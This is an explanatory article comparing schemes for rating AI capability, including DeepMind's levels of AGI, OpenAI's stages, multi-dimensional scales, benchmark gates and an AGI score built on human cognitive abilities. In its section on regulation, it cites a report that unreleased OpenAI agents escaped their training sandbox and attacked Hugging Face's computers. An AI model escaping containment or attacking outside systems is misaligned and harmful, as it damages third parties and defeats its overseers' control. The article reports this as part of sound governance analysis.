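| 71% to 100% | Emerging |

Ten percent is clearly not "most", but the word can reasonably mean either two thirds or three quarters, and this system's level depends on which threshold is used.

Morris and colleagues define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, and later say that a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark can count as general for practical purposes. They do not set an exact figure, but they expect it to be very high. They doubt it will be 100%, because individual people's abilities are also uneven and we still call them generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example of a possible threshold, so the stricter result, Emerging, is probably closer to what they had in mind.

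*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and even stricter description. It treats a system's level as the "floor" of its general capability, with its strengths rising above that in spikes. Taken literally, a floor is the lowest score, so one bad task in 100 would hold a system down however well it did on the other 99. Morris and colleagues probably don't intend that, since they still cite the original levels, but the word does suggest a share of tasks nearer to 90% than to a bare majority.

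### Changing the comparison group

The thresholds from Level 2 upward refer to skilled adults, and comparing the same system with all adults can change its level.

Suppose some of the 100 tasks each require a specialist skill that only one adult in five has, and the system outperforms everyone who lacks it. On those tasks, its percentile among all adults is 80 plus a fifth of its percentile among skilled adults.

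- Of the 30 tasks on which the system fell short of the 50th percentile, 24 are specialist, and it is at the 30th percentile of skilled adults on each. Among all adults it is at 80 + 6 = 86.
- Of the 30 tasks on which it was between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20 are specialist, and it is at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on each. Among all adults it is at 80 + 12 = 92.

The system now reaches the 50th percentile on 94 tasks and the 90th on 60. It goes up a level under either rule without having improved at anything:

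| Meaning of "most" | Compared with skilled adults | Compared with all adults |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the tasks | Competent | Expert |
| At least 90% of the tasks | Emerging | Competent |

Comparing the system with a more select group of people would lower the result, and the word "skilled" is loose enough to allow this. For writing in English, fluent and literate adults are a much easier standard than professional writers. For drafting a contract, one evaluator might include anyone who has ever drafted one, while another might include only practising lawyers.

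"Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow its own rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system makes better images than most people can draw. This compares DALL-E 2 with everybody, including people who can't draw, and beating most people establishes only the 50th percentile, not the 90th that Expert requires.

Real scores raise the same problem. Morris, Altman and colleagues compared two Google models with people on two tests. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students, contestants averaged 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 98th percentile. On ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of visual puzzles, people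 averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is about the 15th percentile on the same assumption.

On these results, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be an Expert at contest mathematics and below Competent at the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 in mathematics, at the 98.9th percentile and just below Exceptional. It scored 75% on the puzzles, at about the 68th percentile, which is Competent. But Morris, Altman and colleagues treat the mathematics contestants as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a broader sample. The contestants are also teenagers, although the levels refer to adults. The researchers offered the figures only to illustrate a method and assigned neither model a level.

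The evaluator also has to decide what tools the people in the comparison may use. Morris and colleagues think this depends on the task. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The human standard therefore rises as tools improve. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that if people could use any tool, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To rule this out, they allow people only the technology of 2010. An evaluator can set a similar limit at any level by stating the year and the tools allowed.

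### A benchmark that keeps growing

Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) should contain, but did not propose one. They thought the job too complex for one group and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. In their view, the benchmark should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills, and include some open-ended tasks that need human judges. They also leaned towards including dangerous abilities such as deception and advanced biochemistry, tested in isolation, because most of these also have legitimate uses. However, a public test of this kind could help someone train a model to be dangerous.

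Without an agreed list, the evaluator can change a system's level by choosing which tasks to include. Suppose the 100-task system is an excellent translator. If the evaluator replaces 20 of the tasks it fails with 20 language pairs it translates well, the system passes 90 tasks and becomes Competent even under the strict rule. More careful scoring would not fix this, so the evaluator would have to commit to the list before seeing any results, or draw the tasks at random from a pool that other people had agreed on.

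"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. A system would count as general once it passed most of the tasks, including the new ones. There might always be another task that it would fail, but eventually the undiscovered failures would be too specialised or strange to matter in practice. According to The Decoder, Legg has since described a more adversarial version, in which a system first passes a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for weak points, and it qualifies if they find none.

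Testers who search for weaknesses will mostly add tasks that systems fail, which lowers the score of a system that hasn't changed. If they add 20 such tasks to the original 100, the system passes 70 out of 120, or 58%. After another 20, it passes exactly half and loses its Competent rating even under the majority rule. Reports of a level from a living benchmark should therefore include a date and a version number.

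Morris and colleagues say that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, a tester need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is in tension with their levels, which let a system fail some tasks. The two positions are compatible if an ordinary task, such as reading a clock, counts for more than an obscure one. In that case some tasks are compulsory, and they leave open whether any should be.

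### Only two kinds of generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which is a matter of degree, but their matrix has only two columns and they describe a system as "either Narrow or General". For example, the 100-task system performs at the 90th percentile on 40 tasks. If those tasks are unrelated, they are hardly the "clearly scoped" set that makes a system narrow, but they are too few to make it an Expert AGI. Under the 90% rule it is an Emerging AGI, the same rating as a system that never gets beyond the level of an unskilled person.

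*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the matrix by adding a "broad" category between narrow and general. It places that year's language models between broad and general, but says their exact stage is hard to pinpoint. Other researchers have divided generality into five steps. Extra columns allow more precise descriptions of systems but also add boundaries between categories.

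A simpler remedy is to publish the task counts, such as "70 tasks at the 50th percentile, 40 at the 90th and 10 at the 99th", so that readers can apply their own meaning of "most". Morris and colleagues similarly ask developers to describe a model's mixture of performance levels in its documentation.

### Where current systems stand

The placement of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 at Level 1 is out of date because it describes models from September 2023. Even at the time, people could easily misread the levels, since a level number means very little without its column, narrow or general. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* reported Legg as saying in March 2024 that models had reached Level 3, though only as narrow AI. The published matrix had put their best skills at Level 2 in the narrow column and the models as a whole at Level 1 in the general column.

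Neither Google DeepMind nor the researchers who proposed the framework appear to have given any 2026 model an explicit level. A report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both helped write the original framework, comes closest. The report, first published in June 2026 and revised since, uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", which implies that they are still at Level 1.

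This placement is a judgement rather than a test result, because Genewein and colleagues use their terms informally and set the details of levels aside. They describe AGI as matching the median human, whereas Level 2 requires matching the median *skilled* adult. A system that fails the median-human standard also falls short of Level 2, so the implied Level 1 still follows. But a future system could meet the median-human standard without reaching Level 2.

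The two groups also define ASI differently. Morris and colleagues require it to outperform every individual human, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues also say that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, although Morris and colleagues' scale would class it as an Expert or Exceptional AGI.

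Legg's own statements are consistent with the report. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived. He was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. Minimal AGI is roughly Level 2, so he evidently thinks that no system has reached that level yet.

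That month, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika also launched a platform for essays about AGI. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), they write in their opening essay that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be ...". The essay is weaker evidence about Level 2 because it uses Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI. A system could fall short of that definition by lacking a few human cognitive abilities and still be Competent at most tasks.

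A leading model might already reach the 50th percentile on more than half of a reasonable list of tasks, but on fewer than 90% of them. Nobody can check this officially because there is no official list of tasks. Google DeepMind's own work has moved towards scoring each ability separately, in a protocol by Burnell and colleagues, who describe the 2023 levels as a "first step" towards it.

### Deciding how much autonomy to allow

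Morris and colleagues also have a scale for how people and AI divide the work. The last column of the table gives the level of capability at which they think each arrangement is likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper | No AI needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
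| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | A personal assistant that runs by itself | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

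Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones for the same role. To serve as a consultant, a narrow system has to be Expert, while a general one only has to be Emerging. This is because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can consult it about those.

In Google DeepMind's framework, capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy but does not determine it. A system has to be good enough to work at that level, but people still choose whether to use it that way. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will still drive to learn, to take a driving test or for fun, and they might have to drive when bad weather blinds the sensors. An office could use the 100-task system as a collaborator on the ten tasks where it reaches the 99th percentile and as a consultant on tasks where it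 is only Competent. It might choose not to use the system for staff appraisals, however well the system writes them.

Each step up in autonomy also brings new risks, which is another reason to stop below the highest level. According to *Levels of AGI*, tools may cause people to lose skills, collaborators may lead users to treat software as a person, AI experts could displace workers on a large scale, and agents raise the risks of misaligned goals and concentrated power. The definition of an agent also assumes that the system will act as people intend without constant supervision and will consult them when it should. Scoring at the 99th percentile on 90 office tasks would not show that a system does either.

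Developers have built agents without waiting for Exceptional AGI. CNA mentions reports of AI agents that write software, carry out tasks autonomously and help to develop other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI helped to port a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If these systems are still Emerging AGIs, the table suggests they would work as consultants, or at best collaborators.

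Uneven abilities explain part of the mismatch. Morris and colleagues expected a general system's strengths to make more autonomy possible on particular tasks, and software is a good candidate because a computer can check much of the work. People may also be giving some systems more autonomy than their abilities justify, since the table only predicts when an arrangement is likely to succeed, and anyone can try it sooner.

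## Choosing among other level schemes

A system rises through Google DeepMind's levels by doing the same broad set of tasks better. In most other schemes, a system must gain a new ability to reach each level, such as acting without supervision, inventing things or improving itself. Those levels are easier to picture, but they assume that systems acquire abilities in a particular order.

### OpenAI's five stages

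In July 2024, OpenAI presented five levels to its staff as a way of tracking progress. It called them a work in progress and planned to share them with investors and others outside the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of an OpenAI document:

| Level | Name | Description |
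|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization |

Each level describes a different use, such as chatting with the first kind of system, giving a hard problem to the second or giving an errand to the third. No level has a test or a score, so a system's place depends on how people interpret a short description. Bloomberg gives more demanding versions of some of them. Its agents can spend several days acting for a user, while the phrase "systems that can take actions" would include a program that books a restaurant table. Its innovators innovate on their own, which is more than a good search engine does when it helps to "aid in invention". Its reasoners do basic problem-solving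 as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. This is an odd standard because few basic problems require a doctorate.

The word "agent" has not become clearer since. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI now describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own processes and choice of tools. A model that picks its own tools for a 30-second web search could meet Anthropic's definition without being able to do several days of work.

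Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI does not appear on the scale. It might arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or a later, unannounced level. The omission was strange because OpenAI's board could at that time end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring AGI. OpenAI told its staff that it was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. Goldman noted that this was a convenient position, neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead.

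### How much human work is left

*How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses only three levels, which differ mainly in what people still have to do. At Level 1, "Embryonic AGI", a system matches or beats people on particular benchmarks, but someone has to check its work. At Level 2, "Superhuman AGI", it can replace people in real-world tasks, but people still have to build it. At Level 3, "Ultimate AGI", it can take a vague goal and improve itself without human help. Feng and colleagues think this level may be unattainable.

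In one scheme's example, a Level 1 coding assistant suggests code for a programmer to check. A Level 2 assistant also writes the tests and supervises the release. A Level 3 assistant coordinates several Level 2 assistants and needs only high-level instructions.

A checklist of 17 characteristics accompanies the levels. Level 1 requires three of them, Level 2 ten and Level 3 all 17. The checklist sometimes contradicts the text. According to the text, Level 2 systems can make complex decisions and might be creative, but the checklist assigns both abilities only to Level 3. The text also gives playing Go as a rare case of Level 2, although the checklist requires a Level 2 system to transfer knowledge between domains, which a Go program can't do.

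The top level has a more serious problem, because it requires empathy and strong alignment with human values as well as self-improvement. A system that rapidly improved itself but ignored human values would fail the Level 3 checklist, even though it would be the one people most needed to know about. Anyone using the scheme as a warning should track self-improvement separately.

### Four scales instead of one

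Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, don't try to fit everything on one scale. They rate an AI agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, or how far it acts without outside direction; efficacy, or how much it can affect its surroundings; the complexity of the goals it can pursue; and generality. Their steps for generality are:

- G.0: it can't perform a task in any domain.
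- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task.

These steps fill the gap between "narrow" and "general" in Google DeepMind's matrix, but they don't specify how well the system has to perform. The system from the previous section reached the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of 100 tasks and the 90th on 40. With each task treated as a separate domain, it is at G.4 if working successfully means reaching the 50th percentile and at G.3 if it means reaching the 90th. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel evidently had a fairly low standard in mind, because they put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, which they call "multiple task domain mastery".

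They rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or exceeds ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it is reasonable to call it the more advanced agent. ChatGPT-3.5 and the Waymo car can't be ranked this way, because the car is ahead on three dimensions and behind on generality. Anyone who put both on a single scale would have to decide whether driving across a city unaided counts for more than discussing law, cooking and poetry.

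### Level gates

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, also keeps scores separate, but then turns them into a level by setting a minimum for each. The scheme groups tests into "batteries", and batteries into families such as reasoning, planning and tool use. A system's score for a family is its score on the worst battery in it:

F_f(π) = the lowest value of F(π, B) among all batteries B in family f

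The system is at level ℓ if

F_f(π) ≥ θ_(f,ℓ) for every family f

- π is the system.
- F(π, B) is its score on battery B, here from 0 to 1.
- θ_(f,ℓ) is the threshold, or "gate", for family f at level ℓ.

The system also has to stay above every gate when testers make controlled changes to the tasks and their settings.

Suppose a level has three families with two batteries each, and every gate is at 0.70.

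| System | Reasoning | Planning | Memory | Average of all six | Reaches the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.50 | 0.85 | No |
| B | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.73 | Yes |

System A has a much higher average but misses the level because of one memory battery. It would have passed if scores were averaged within each family, since its two memory scores average 0.725. Whether the gate ranks the systems better depends on what the weak battery measures. If it tests whether a hospital assistant remembers a patient's allergies for a week, excellent planning doesn't make up for a low score. If it tests recall of random digits, most users would be better off with System A.

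Gates are also sensitive to mistakes in the tests. Adding a battery can lower a family's score but never raise it, so one battery with a faulty answer key can hold back every system. Chance matters more too, because a system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent batteries has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

The choice of harness can also determine whether a model passes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness made for OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. With a gate at 70%, the model would pass only with the first harness.

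In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticises "narrative ladders" that describe levels but give no way to measure them. That paper sets numerical thresholds, which *The Geometry of Benchmarks* does not. For example, the planning score must reach 0.5 at Level 2, 0.7 at Level 3 and 0.9 at Level 4. A Level 2 system must also keep at least 80% of its overall score for seven days while testers change the software around it, with nobody stepping in to fix it.

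Each of these scores measures how far a system has come from a chosen baseline towards a chosen target, such as the performance of an expert team, so the score depends on both choices. If the baseline is 40 points and the target is 90, a system with 75 points scores (75 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.70. With a baseline of 50, the same system scores (75 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.625, which is below the Level 3 gate for planning. Evaluators therefore need to publish the baseline and target along with the level.

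The two papers, dated 16 days apart, also give different meanings to the same level numbers. In the November paper, Level 2 is "Self-Improving AI" and requires a system to improve itself for at least seven days in a row. In the December paper's examples, Level 2 is a broadly capable assistant with a short memory, and self-improvement defines Level 4. The December paper contains no test data, and the November paper illustrates its scale with synthetic experiments, so the method is more developed than the levels.

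### Levels for robots

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, propose five levels for robots that could eventually do open-ended tasks as well as people do.

| Level | What the robot can do | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | One task, such as grasping objects | Copes with unfamiliar surroundings |
| L2 | Sequences of known tasks, such as grasping and then cutting | Breaks an instruction into steps |
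| L3 | Many different kinds of task, but not reliably new ones | Full range of senses; adapts while it is moving |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has not seen before | Physical world models |
| L5 | Almost anything people need day to day | Self-awareness and understanding of social relationships |

In Wang and Sun's scheme, world models appear at L4, where robots have learned physical laws well enough to make accurate predictions. Self-awareness is fully present at L5. By self-awareness, they mean that a robot understands its own identity, its continuity over time and its objectives, and keeps updating that understanding throughout its life. Instructions that tell the robot what it is would not be enough. Wang and Sun place the robots of May 2025 between L1 and L2.

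The paper is less consistent about the order than its table of levels suggests. In the table, L1 to L3 require no humanlike cognition, L4 requires some and L5 requires all of it, but a later section calls the same abilities essential at every level. These abilities include procedural memory, which lets a robot build up skills over time, and it is hard to see why a robot would need to be self-aware first.

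The position of world models is also debatable. An L3 robot has to adapt to changes as they happen. To catch a glass sliding off a tray, it has to predict where the glass will be in half a second, which already takes a simple world model. L4 makes more sense as the point at which the model becomes good enough for unfamiliar tasks. Chojecki sets a minimum score for world models much earlier, at Level 2, but measures them by how well a system's stated probabilities match the facts. A system that knows many facts could score well without being able to predict where the glass will go.

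### Do abilities arrive in a fixed order?

A single level number fully describes a system only if reaching a level guarantees the abilities of every level below it. Five abilities that a system can either have or lack give 32 possible combinations. A strict five-level scheme covers only six of these (none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five), so the other 26 don't fit any level properly.

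Some of those 26 already exist. In 2021 AlphaFold was helping biologists by predicting protein structures, so it could "aid in invention", but it couldn't hold a conversation. A Waymo car takes actions but isn't a chatbot. The upper levels don't depend on each other in any obvious way, since an organisation such as a chain of launderettes can run for decades without inventing anything.

OpenAI presumably had general-purpose models in mind, and for those its order has worked better as a rough history. Chatbots came first, followed by models that reason well, act and make discoveries. But the stages overlapped from the beginning. When OpenAI announced the levels, it was already working on a project called Strawberry, which according to Axios was meant to reason at a human level, plan ahead and carry out research independently. Those abilities cover at least Levels 2 and 3. The order in which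 abilities first appear is also weak evidence of whether a later system has mastered the earlier ones.

GPT-6 Astra shows how far the later abilities have come. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that it can fill out tax returns, order food and, in under three minutes, finish a job search that would take a person five hours. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models are now solving mathematical problems that had stood for 100 years. A hypothetical system with a jagged profile could have those strengths and still be unable to reliably read a wall clock or count the people in a photograph.

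On OpenAI's scale, this system is at Level 4 if the highest matching description counts, because it makes discoveries. If it must also meet every lower description, it is at Level 1, because human-level problem-solving surely includes reading a clock. OpenAI's published descriptions don't specify which rule applies. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the system is at Level 1 as long as some real-world tasks still need a person to read the clock, even though it has the creativity that their checklist reserves for Level 3. Chojecki's gates would also limit its level if one of the families tested vision, but the separate scores would show why. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme handles this system most easily, because a system can score high on autonomy and goal complexity whatever its generality.

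Other researchers have tried changing the order or removing it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* puts depth before breadth. Its first stage requires a system to perform at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one field, but only as well as an unskilled person elsewhere. Later stages extend the expertise to about 20% of typical tasks and then to about 90%. This suits a model that excels at medicine before it is good at most other things. The order is still fixed, however, and a system that was competent in every field but lacked expertise would not reach the first stage.

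*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) defines five levels by how many of five architectural features a system has, such as combining information from several senses or coordinating specialised components. Counting features largely avoids the problem of ordering them, but it makes the level less informative, because two systems with three features each might have only one in common.

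### Which scheme to use

OpenAI's stages are the most useful for explaining AI to the public, because most people can picture an assistant that talks, then one that runs errands, then one that does research. The stages work best as names for kinds of system. "This model can act as an agent for several hours" is clearer than "this model is at Level 3", and it doesn't imply that the model has mastered everything at Levels 1 and 2.

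Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales suit regulators better, because each leads to a different decision. A system with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy helps determine how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity helps determine how hard it will be to check that the system is doing what people want, and generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough. New tools can change a model's ratings, so an approval should cover the model together with its tools.

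Their efficacy scale distinguishes simulated environments, environments that a system can influence only through people, and physical environments. A regulator adopting the scale would want to add a category for direct action on real computer systems. Formosa Deportiva reports that in summer 2026, unreleased models under development at OpenAI formed groups of hundreds of agents, escaped from their isolated training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack fits none of the three existing categories, because the agents acted on another company's real computers without needing a person to act for them and without moving physical objects.

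Engineers can use level gates to decide whether a system is ready for release, provided they choose families that suit the job. A company building a hospital assistant could set a strict gate for memory and leave out robotics. For robot makers, the requirements Wang and Sun list are more useful than the level numbers. Most of the robots they reviewed had to finish processing an instruction before they could start moving. A team whose robot grasps objects well but has this limitation can work on faster responses without first deciding whether the robot is at L1 or L2.

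## Calculating an AGI score from tests of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. A system gets a score from 0% to 100% on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, and 100% means AGI. The paper's 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the ten abilities.

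The standard is more demanding than "well-educated" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, so a history graduate who has forgotten calculus would fall short. But it doesn't represent the combined knowledge of all educated people, so a system needn't be both a good surgeon and a good tax lawyer. The score doesn't include physical skills or the economic value of the work.

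People can use this standard without its accompanying test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires all ten abilities, not just many tasks.

### Where the ten abilities come from

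Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory grew out of a pattern in test results. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even very different ones. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, caused this pattern. Psychologists examine such proposals by using factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, or factors, that would explain the correlations among many tests.

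If *g* were the only thing two tests had in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their correlations with *g*. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates with *g* at 0.8, a history quiz at 0.7 and a test of rotating shapes in one's head at 0.6. Vocabulary would then correlate with shape rotation at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and with history at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the real figures were 0.48 and 0.75, *g* alone would explain the first but not the second. Vocabulary and history would seem to share something narrower as well, such as acquired knowledge.

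Psychologists repeated this kind of analysis for most of a century. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the results and arranged the abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. CHC theory combines Carroll's layers with an earlier model by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly.

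*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten AI abilities with a list of 16 broad human ones. It counts six human abilities as missing from the AI list, most of them to do with smell, touch and movement. The remaining ten don't match the AI abilities exactly, because Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and group reaction time with other kinds of speed. They also leave out the general factor, *g*, which isn't needed to calculate the AGI score because the score is the sum of the scores for the ten abilities.

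### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives one sample task for each, with the scores of two OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 4 | 10 |
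| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, using only feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
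| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability score is the sum of smaller scores. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2), planning (1) and working out what other people know (2), half marks for finding rules in patterns (2 out of 4), and 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which the card-sorting task tests.

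GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Reasoning and mathematics accounted for 13 of those points. Sight and hearing accounted for another 10, because GPT-4 could not process images or sound.

Storage was the largest gap, and neither model scored any points for it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that these models were "frozen" after training and started afresh with every new session. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. Testers must open a new session before asking about earlier material, so that the system can't look back through the conversation. In one task, they teach the system a made-up cipher. After 48 hours' worth of experiences, they refer to the cipher by name and ask for a message in it.

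### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90%, despite having a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine constrained by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up scores for separate abilities.

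Two stricter rules are the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and the minimum (the lowest score). Both give GPT-5 a score of 0 because it scores 0 on at least one ability. The table applies all three rules to GPT-5 and some invented systems, with each ability scored out of 100.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
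| GPT-5 with storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 100 for nine abilities, 0 for storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 for nine abilities, 5 for storage | 90.5 | 74 | 5 |
| 90 for every ability | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The average gives the last three systems almost the same score, although one can't remember the previous day and another is very good at everything. The geometric mean separates them but is too sensitive near zero. If a system went from remembering nothing to remembering one thing in twenty, its score would jump from 0 to 74. The minimum is easier to interpret, but it rises only when the weakest ability improves.

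Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines a range of rules instead of choosing one. They all come from a single formula:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the still stricter harmonic mean.

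Fourati's final score is the average of AGI_p over every p from −1 to 1, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. The same calculation gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than 0 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant to keep the formula working. That 16% has little meaning, since making the constant a thousand times smaller would halve it to 8%. The final score depends much less on the constant and would still be about 22% with a true zero, but it depends heavily on the range of p. GPT-5 scores almost nothing when p is negative, so averaging from 0 to 1 would nearly double its final score.

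To support the 24% score, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are on unrelated scales and the puzzles don't test long-term memory, which is what lowered GPT-5's score to 24%. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because none of the 17 benchmarks measures whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. Fourati warns that a combined score covers only the abilities tested.

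### Scores for 2026 models

No 2026 model appears to have a published AGI score. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still uses their published scores.

The 57% is therefore out of date for leading systems. On a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored about 126, Gemini 3 Pro about 153 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026. Nobody can convert these figures into AGI scores, because the index is not a percentage and measures different things. Results on individual tasks give some clues. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the card-sorting task that GPT-5 failed as related to ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since needed fewer moves than human solvers on 96% of the levels,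 according to Live Science, so it would probably earn the point for adaptation. Adaptation makes up only 1% of the total score, though, compared with 10% for storage.

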